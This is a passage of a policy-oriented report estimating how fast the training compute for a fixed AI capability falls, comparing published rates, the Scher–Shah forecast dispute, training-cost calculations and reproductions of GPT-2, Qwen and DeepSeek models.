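A third group started from METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined how the horizon grows with compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In their framework, time horizons grow over the years because of more compute and better algorithms, so any growth that compute doesn't explain comes from algorithms. They estimated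 the contribution of algorithms at about 3.5-fold a year.

The relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a similar slope in both families. But the horizons for Qwen are inferred from other tests, and those for Llama come from a less careful run than METR's usual ones. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

### The published rates compared

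| Estimate | Models covered | Central rate per year | Range | Time for compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated) | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Up to 2025, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | 15 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Up to 2025, mostly pre-training | 3–3.5× | 2–40× (95%) | 22–25 months |
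| MIRI, median of Scher's lines | 2023–2025 | 16× | – | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average of Scher's lines | 2023–2025 | 57× | – | 7 months |
| MIRI, Scher's own judgement | The recent past and the year ahead | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's judgement in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 12 months |

Some of the ranges are statistical confidence intervals, which assume that the equation is right. Others are what one person finds believable after reading the literature, and Ho says his own answer might change for trivial reasons.

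The statistical models mostly give lower rates than the line fits, partly because they measure something closer to frontier progress. Another reason is that all of these studies capture post-training poorly, since developers publish so little about the compute they use for it. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training, although the scores include any gains from post-training. He thinks the missing compute is usually less than a tenth of the total.

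The little evidence on post-training suggests large gains. Ho's survey lists individual techniques that are usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and a gain of about tenfold from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. These are single jumps, however, and nobody knows how often to expect one. Anthropic has informally estimated a rate of threefold a year for post-training, but gave no reasoning. Multiplying that by the threefold rate for pre-training would give a combined rate of ninefold a year.

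Ho also makes a comparison that requires very little modelling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a general knowledge test. He uses the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate a gain of two- to fivefold a year. That is below his best guess, but it supports his view that software progress is several-fold a year and unlikely to be much less.

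### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticised Scher's analysis soon after it appeared. He thought that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. In the common view, their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so others could easily match the models with less. Shah suggested keeping separate figures for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

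Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, while the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. He also pointed to steep lines at scores that involved neither model. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but still thought the change was significant for what was probably the effect of one model. Scher also tried using only models released since July 2024, to exclude older scores that Artificial Analysis had only estimated. The median was then about 17 and the weighted average about 70.

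The reruns show that Scher's median doesn't depend on Grok 3, but Shah's distinction between efficient and wasteful leaders still matters a lot for a control. If the relevant capability first appeared in a model that used far more compute than necessary, the compute needed for it may fall very quickly in the first few months and more slowly after that.

Missing models add to this problem. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute, but it isn't in the data because it has no good public compute estimate. Including it would have made that line less steep. Shah still expects that leaving out closed models usually makes the estimated rate too low.

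Shah's second complaint was that the slopes were unstable. They ranged from 1.15-fold a year to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher included, and adding Grok 4 produced far more absurd values. Shah considered a method that produces such numbers unreliable. Scher replied that the variation makes any particular rate doubtful, but that most of the slopes are still well above threefold a year. His own judgement of 20-fold a year, with an interval from 2 to 200, already allows for this uncertainty.

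A further objection, harder to answer with a rerun, is that developers tune newer models more heavily to the popular tests, and more of the test questions leak into training data over time. A new model may therefore have less real ability than an old one with the same score. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier. Ho thinks test tuning should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because some of the gains carry over to other work. Anyone estimating the life of a control can reduce the problem by using a private test of the capability in question.

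Shah also noted that newer models more often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. He still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up.

### When laboratories differ in the quality of their software

In their statistical approach, Ho and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so a university group and a leading company would get equally good results from the same compute in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this false assumption can make the estimated rate too high or too low.

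The bias arises because developers know roughly how good their methods are when they decide how much data and compute to use. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation will attribute some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate progress in methods. But a company with excellent methods might instead use less data, since it is already ahead of its competitors. In that case, the equation will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate progress in methods.

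Whitfill tested this with simulated models, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% when good methods were moderately correlated with large datasets, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. The exact figures depend on his settings, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

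In the real data, he found a reason to suspect that the published rate of progress is too high. The exponent that links data to loss is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so the published rate could be overstated about ninefold.

Because a growth rate is an exponent, dividing it by nine would reduce threefold annual growth to the ninth root of three, or about 1.13-fold. The compute for a given capability would fall by only 11 or 12% a year, and most controls could last for decades. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, because the two exponents may differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his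 paper.

For catch-up since 2023, a rate as low as 1.13 is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Even the line for GPT-4's level, one of the slower ones in Scher's data, has a rate of 8.6. Line fits don't have to split credit between data and methods, so this bias doesn't affect them in the same way. But when an inefficient developer reaches a score first and an efficient one reaches it next, the line makes the difference between the two companies look like progress over time.

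Nearly all the published rates also depend on the assumption that improvements save the same share of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this assumption, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for measurements at several scales to test it.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher turned his estimate into a prediction, and Shah answered with his own. Both began from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They predicted the lowest training compute with which any model would reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026:

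| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2–200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² – 10²⁴ | 13× (4–63×) |

After a long argument over methods, Scher and Shah expected nearly the same result, and Scher said he also found Shah's figure quite likely. Shah's forecast relied partly on Scher's data, which he took at face value. Shah also expected the test to exaggerate real catch-up, so he thinks the true rate is lower than 13.

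The date has passed, but no published result appears to settle either forecast. Looking up which models now score 65 would not help, because Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, and a 65 is now much more demanding than it was on the scale the forecasts used.

Settling the question would require running the 2025 version of the tests on recent small models, or placing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the new scale and finding the model that matches it with the least training compute. Shah's central forecast is roughly the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The compute estimate for the model with the lowest figure would also need careful checking, because one wrong entry can easily set the record.

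A government or company that makes such a forecast for a control should therefore keep a fixed copy of the test and record which version it used. Otherwise, it may not be able to tell a year later whether the control has expired.

### Which rate to use now

Papers from 2026 contain few new measurements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the sixfold rate and advises readers to look up the latest estimates because all of them are very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four existing estimates, including the nine-month halving time for image classification, which has a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The pooled figures are meant for a model of how AI might speed up its own development, so they are a poor substitute for a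 measurement of catch-up.

Controls designed around an outdated rate of decline can miss the training runs they are meant to catch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and correctly concludes that inspectors will have to monitor more and more compute or cover a wide range from the start. Over three years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 at threefold a year and by a factor of 1,000 at tenfold. If inspectors planned for the threefold rate and the actual rate was tenfold, they would end up looking for training runs almost 40 times larger than those that mattered.

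For a general-purpose language model, the most reasonable starting point is Ho's estimate that the training compute for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The estimate accounts for post-training and draws on several methods whose errors differ at least partly. It also lies between the statistical models, which are probably too low for catch-up, and Scher's lines, which are probably too high. But it is still one informed person's guess, so a plan that works at tenfold but fails at twentyfold is not safe.

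The best estimate may be above or below the middle of the range, depending on the capability. A higher rate is sensible if the first model to reach the capability was known for using a lot of compute, or if other developers can freely train on that model's outputs. A rate in the lower half of the range is more likely if the first developer was efficient and keeps both its methods and its model closed. Specialised systems, such as models of proteins, need an estimate from their own field, because all of these rates come from general language models.

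## Working out what a particular actor would have to pay

Ho's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year is an average based mostly on developers who can afford large training runs. A small company or a criminal group may not get the same reduction. Its costs would also depend on the price of chips, staff and data.

### Why small training runs may gain less

An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines this with a function. Suppose an old algorithm reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, and a new one reaches the same level with

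*C* / *f*(*C*)

Then *f*(*C*) is the compute-equivalent gain, which grows with *C* if the improvement is scale-dependent.

The paper's main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. According to Epoch AI's essay, which summarises the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revision of the paper puts the first figure at 7.9.) So thirty times the compute raised the gain about fourfold, or about 2.6 times for each tenfold increase. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000 times.

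The figure for 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer runs at about 10¹⁸. The result is sensitive to small errors in the slope, and more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better.

The paper found only one other improvement whose savings depended strongly on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The other changes it tested, such as new optimisers and activation functions, together cut compute less than tenfold and seemed to save about the same share at any scale. Multiplying published gains overstates their combined effect. Judging by their individual results, four refinements to the original Transformer should have cut compute 3.4-fold, but together they cut it only 1.3-fold.

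For runs of about 10²² FLOP, the revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as low as 20 times, less than the 32 times Moore's law would give in ten years. By these estimates, small developers benefited far less from new algorithms than large ones did.

Scale dependence would also slow the spread of a capability that first took a large run. Each improvement reduces the compute needed, so the next one applies to a smaller run and saves less. As an invented example, take a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a series of improvements that each save tenfold at that size. In the right-hand column, the saving shrinks by a factor of 2.6 for each tenfold fall in compute, as in the LSTM experiments:

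| Improvements so far | FLOP needed if the saving is the same at every scale | FLOP needed if the saving shrinks with scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |

After three improvements, an actor who can afford only 10²² FLOP has the capability in one case and still needs 12 times as much compute in the other. But the right-hand column is extreme because every improvement in it is as scale-dependent as the switch to Transformers.

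That switch also happened only once. Mixture-of-experts models are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger ones seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant advantage of about twofold over ordinary Transformers. Someone who already uses a Transformer therefore can't count on the past gains over LSTMs continuing.

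### Better data helps small actors too

The LSTM experiments did not test the effect of data quality. If better data explains much of the fall in required compute, small actors may be in a better position, since many good datasets are free to download.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, compared the two causes directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model-building recipe and one public body of text. They trained models on combinations of the recipes and texts, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo-2) cut it 3.7-fold.

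The two gains overlap, so multiplying them, which gives 44-fold, overstates the total. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That rate is well below most estimates of catch-up. Patel and Han offer several reasons, including that some improvements help only in larger runs and that they did not study synthetic data. Harder tests, such as programming, might also have given quite different results.

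Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text and would run short of data if its developer filtered too strictly. If they are right, data improvements would help small training runs more than large ones, the opposite of what happened with the Transformer.

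But the free datasets are not the best ones. According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, and the data supplier Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue. A small group can download filtered web text but can't buy data on that scale. It may be able to get some of the benefit by distilling a stronger model.

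The case for data is also weaker for the latest models than for older ones. The essay cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the best argument for the data view, but Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning, new optimisers and larger changes to model design. Ho still thinks better data is the likelier explanation for recent progress, since capabilities improved during a year when training compute grew little. He concludes that both causes matter.

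This makes the tenfold rate quite doubtful for a small actor, but it gives no firm basis for a much lower one. Scale dependence is a reason to try a lower rate as well, especially for a capability that only very large runs have produced so far. Someone designing a control should not rely on the lower rate to keep the control effective, because the strongest evidence for that rate comes from a switch that every developer has already made.

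### How much compute it takes to invent the improvements

Restricting an actor's compute might also keep it from discovering better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

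About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed a lot of hardware to test.

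These figures leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, and whatever closed companies discovered and kept secret. However, researchers under a cap would probably look for ways to use less compute. The count also treats all 36 innovations as equal, so the half that a cap would have blocked could account for more or less than half of the total gain.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago sort innovations by how much compute they need to be useful. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent, and estimate that the first reduces the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and the second about 7-fold. Smaller advances, such as a better way of encoding word order, help at any size. In experiments with small models, a combination of these reduced the compute needed by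 up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and made little difference to the larger ones tested, so the claim that they help at scale rests on other people's results.

The two studies are compatible because one concerns the compute needed to discover a method and the other concerns the compute needed to benefit from it. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but its largest savings came in runs too large for eight chips. A small group can therefore contribute new methods that mainly help richer developers. It may also discard a good method because it looks useless in small tests.

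Caps may become more effective as research uses more compute. Barnett found that the compute used for innovations that needed real training grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical experiment will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 and the typical cluster will have about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow research, even though they would still be well below what the largest training runs used in 2025.

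### Turning operations into dollars

To put a price on a training run, divide its FLOP by the useful work that one chip does in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

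10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to $1.4 million. An actor with the money may still lack the chips or the time, since the work would take 29 days on a thousand chips, about nine and a half months on a hundred, and almost ten years on eight.

Two dollars an hour is now too low an estimate for most buyers. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts, which are usually cheaper than short rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction index far below the median advertised price in the same week of October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices from late November. The prices IntuitionLabs collected for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, are higher still.

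| Price basis | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $1.2 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $1.6 million |
| Transactions, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $1.9 million |
| Implied rental price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $2.0 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $2.5 million |
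| AWS prepaid block, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $4.1 million |
| AWS on demand, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $6.88 | $4.8 million |

The right row depends on the actor. A company that can sign a one-year contract pays close to the lowest price. Someone who needs a cluster for only a few weeks, or who wants to avoid questions from the seller, will pay more.

A general estimate for late 2026 can reasonably use $2.95. At that price, 10²³ FLOP costs about $200,000. The cost rises in proportion to the number of operations, so 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $20 million and 10²⁶ about $200 million. The $20 million is almost three times Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 2024. Some of the difference may come from other assumptions about the chips, but it also makes the projection of $1.4 million for 2028 look too low.

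Newer chips do more work per hour, but they aren't necessarily cheaper to use. On 28 November Nvidia's B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, so it would have to do about 3.7 times as much useful work as an H100 to train a model at the same cost. Price indexes also disagree, and another one, from the start-up Liquid Compute, had put the B300 at $7.19 earlier that month. S&P Global Energy, which is launching its own daily price assessments, says prices are hard to compare because chip generations, providers, services and contracts differ.

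### Whether the chip shortage has reversed the fall in hardware costs

The cost of renting a given chip had been falling, but it rose in 2026. The B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, so the price of $7.19 was a 58% increase in a year. Asianet Newsable reported increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent, though old chips normally get cheaper.

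Buyers have faced higher prices too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and was later listed at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The article also reports a forecast that memory chips will stay scarce through 2027, and notes that small firms have less bargaining power than large ones. Sellers of complete servers have raised prices by at least 20 to 30% between contract and delivery, according to Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on server prices.

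All of this is consistent with chips still improving. Epoch AI's trend of 49% more performance per dollar each year compares successive generations, and a shortage can temporarily raise the price of every generation. Long-run charts may not show such a temporary rise. The series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, uses purchase prices and theoretical peak speed and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

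Software progress affects the cost more than the shortage does. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in a year while rents rise 58%, the capability still becomes more than six times cheaper. The higher rent delays an actor by about two and a half months compared with constant rents. But if the compute only halves, which is the low end of Ho's range, the same rise in rents cancels most of the saving, and the cost falls by only about a fifth.

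An estimate for the next year should therefore use current rents and assume no improvement in hardware prices, then check the result against the 49% trend. Rents could also fall quickly. New American rules in November restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips, and data centres elsewhere in Asia began offering their spare capacity to American buyers. These controls on one group may have lowered the price for others.

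### Experiments, staff and data

The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the final run of a frontier model at tens of millions of dollars. With earlier runs and experiments, the total could be around $100 million. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the total would be two to five times the cost of the final run.

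A follower needs fewer experiments than the leader, but it still has to get a published recipe to work on its own equipment. It also needs people who know how to do this, and a criminal group may find it harder to hire them than to rent chips.

Take the group with $5 million that wants a model able to exploit unknown flaws in server software. If it spent everything on the final run at $2.95 an hour, it could afford about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An invented but more complete budget might look like this:

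| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten people for a year, at $200,000 each | $2.0 million |
| Collecting and preparing data | $0.5 million |
| Experiments | $1.25 million |
| Final run | $1.25 million |

The final run then has about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what the simple calculation gave. If the compute required falls tenfold each year, that difference amounts to about seven months of delay.

Staff and data costs do not fall with compute costs. After two years at the tenfold rate, the experiments and final run for the same capability would together cost only $25,000 at today's rents, but staff and data would still cost $2.5 million. The total would have fallen by only about half, despite a 99% fall in the compute cost. A group with $1 million still could not afford the project unless it could do the work with fewer people or start from someone else's model.

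The calculation can also overstate the cost for some actors. A university already employs researchers, and a state may own chips that would otherwise sit idle. Each actor's estimate should include only what that actor would have to obtain for the project.

### What export controls add to the price

In March 2024 CNAS forecast that American export controls would raise the cost of training about tenfold by 2027 for developers who could use only older chips. It expected this to delay those developers by only two to three years in reaching any given capability. CNAS assumed that the rules would stay at the same technical level and be "maximally effective", and that better algorithms would remain widely available.

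The tenfold cost penalty and the expected delay are consistent with each other. CNAS assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight or nine months, so a tenfold fall takes 27 to 30 months. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the same cost penalty would cause a delay of only a year. Across his range of 2- to 50-fold a year, the delay would be between about seven months and a little over three years. The cost penalty may therefore be right even if the expected delay is too long.

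It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027, and no published study appears to have measured the penalty. But the controls were not fully effective. Until the new rules in November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and The Business Times also describes allegations of smuggling through a company in Singapore. Those companies may have paid more than American ones, but they were not limited to old chips. The new rules may have more effect. EconoTimes reported that GLM-5.5, which the Chinese developer Z.AI had been expected to release in November, might not appear until 2027.

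The assumption about algorithms has held up better. Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, since their existing hardware is enough for most of the work. DeepSeek's efficient use of export-compliant chips, whatever its exact costs, supports this view. But his own trend suggests this could change by 2028 if experiments keep growing.

Price may be the wrong measure for a developer under export controls. Sanderson and colleagues cite DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. Even a company that can pay ten times the normal price for a run needs enough chips to buy or rent. An estimate for such a developer should start with how many chips it can get and how long it can use them. With 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, a developer could complete about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in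 90 days. If the chips are half as fast, it needs 20,000 of them or 180 days.

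## Checking the rate against models that have been reproduced

A reproduction shows what a developer needed to match an earlier model, so it can be used to check the tenfold rate. But some developers train a model from scratch, while others start with a free model or copy the reasoning of a stronger one. The cost they publish usually covers only their own work.

### GPT-2 since 2019

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has reproduced it several times. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. All his runs used one machine with eight H100s. *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (Tom's Hardware) describes the first run, and the *Leaderboard* for nanochat,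 his current project, records the latest.

| Run | Training time | Cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 | – |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 24 hours | $672 | Newer chips, better-filtered text |
| Karpathy, early nanochat | about 12 hours | about $300 | New code base |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | New optimiser, changes to the model's design |
| Karpathy, early March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | Mainly a different public dataset |
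| Karpathy, 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes found by an AI system working alone |

The two March costs assume the January machine price of $24 an hour. Karpathy calculates that the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year up to January. By March it had fallen a thousandfold, or about 2.7-fold a year.

The nanochat runs had to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The models don't copy GPT-2's design, and one that barely passes may still be worse at something the tests leave out. Some runs also pass by luck. When Karpathy repeated the early March run seven times, the average was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven models fell below it.

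The $73 also leaves out a lot of work, because it covers only the time spent training and not the experiments behind each record. Karpathy took most of his improvements from modded-nanogpt, a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. His January run used FineWeb-Edu, a free dataset that Hugging Face had filtered with the help of scores from a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. So even a model trained from scratch can benefit from somebody else's large model.

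### How much of the saving came from fewer operations

The fall in GPT-2's cost combines better software with cheaper chips, so it can't be compared directly with the catch-up rate. OpenAI did not publish the training compute, but Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, accepts Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens. The standard approximation then gives

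6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Karpathy's January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 21 times less than the original. Over seven years, that is a reduction of only about 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach thinks the number of tokens could be wrong by a factor of three either way, which would put the rate between 1.3 and 1.8.

Gundlach also breaks down the saving up to the 2024 run. He attributes about tenfold to cheaper computation, threefold to fewer operations, and a little over twofold to the remaining factors, such as keeping the chips busier. His figure for the H100's peak speed is about twice what the chip can do in ordinary 16-bit training, so he probably attributes too much of the saving to cheaper computation and too little to the remaining factors.

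The modded-nanogpt competition shows the software gains in more detail. METR (2026) examined 77 successive records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes on the same type of machine. Most of this gain came from applying existing techniques. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries, a factor of 3 to techniques they adapted, and a factor of 1.6 to ideas that originated in the competition.

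The first 20 records mostly brought an old training recipe up to date, so contributors used several years of earlier research in a few months. Counting only the period of the competition would therefore exaggerate the field's rate of progress. Gundlach and Whitfill each estimated the gain since 2019 at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year in operations. The competition keeps the training data fixed. When Gundlach adds a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it, his rate rises to about 2.2-fold a year.

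All of these rates are far below tenfold a year. If the compute needed for GPT-2's abilities had fallen tenfold every year since 2019, it would now be around 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 can do in less than a second. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold rate implies that it was a million times more efficient, although the two models are not that different in design.

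One reason for the gap is that GPT-2 is small. Gundlach's rate is almost the same as the 1.58-fold a year he and his colleagues found for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Another reason is that GPT-2's abilities come from pre-training alone, while Ho's estimate includes post-training. The tenfold rate is therefore a poor guide to capabilities that already take very little compute. For those, the evidence better supports a rate near twofold, although it comes from one old model and a few simple tests.

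### Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give a much higher rate. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with about 73 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The smaller model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the number of operations:

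| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, April 2025 | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

The newer model came out about seven and a half months later and needed about a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. At Ho's central rate, the compute would have fallen only about fourfold over those months.

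Qwen3-30B-A3B clearly beats the older model when it reasons before answering, but that comparison favours it because reasoning uses extra compute when the model runs. Without post-training, the two models have very similar scores, so most of the saving in training compute remains even without reasoning. The newer model can be more expensive to use, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens.

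An outsider could not have repeated this with only 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to extract and generate some of the training text, and trained the small Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones. It also had the staff, code and unpublished experience from Qwen2.5. The 40-fold rate therefore describes how quickly a company can reduce the compute needed to match its own earlier model, and a competitor would probably take longer. The rate also comes from a single pair of unusually efficient models, so it supports the upper part of Ho's range for a well-placed developer but is weak evidence for a typical rate.

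### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for each part of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
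| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These figures are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the stated hours, each chip would have to perform about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is normal for this hardware. At the late-2026 rent of $2.95 an hour, the same number of chip-hours would cost $8.2 million.

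DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored lower than both on factual questions in English and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering.

The $5.6 million is a rental price for the final training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate, which covers hardware the company could use for many projects.

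The $10,000 figure for post-training is particularly incomplete because DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which it had not yet released, to teach V3 to reason. Anyone without such a model would have had to build one first or find another source of worked solutions.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had shown the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and released the full o1 on 5 December. R1 came a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full model.

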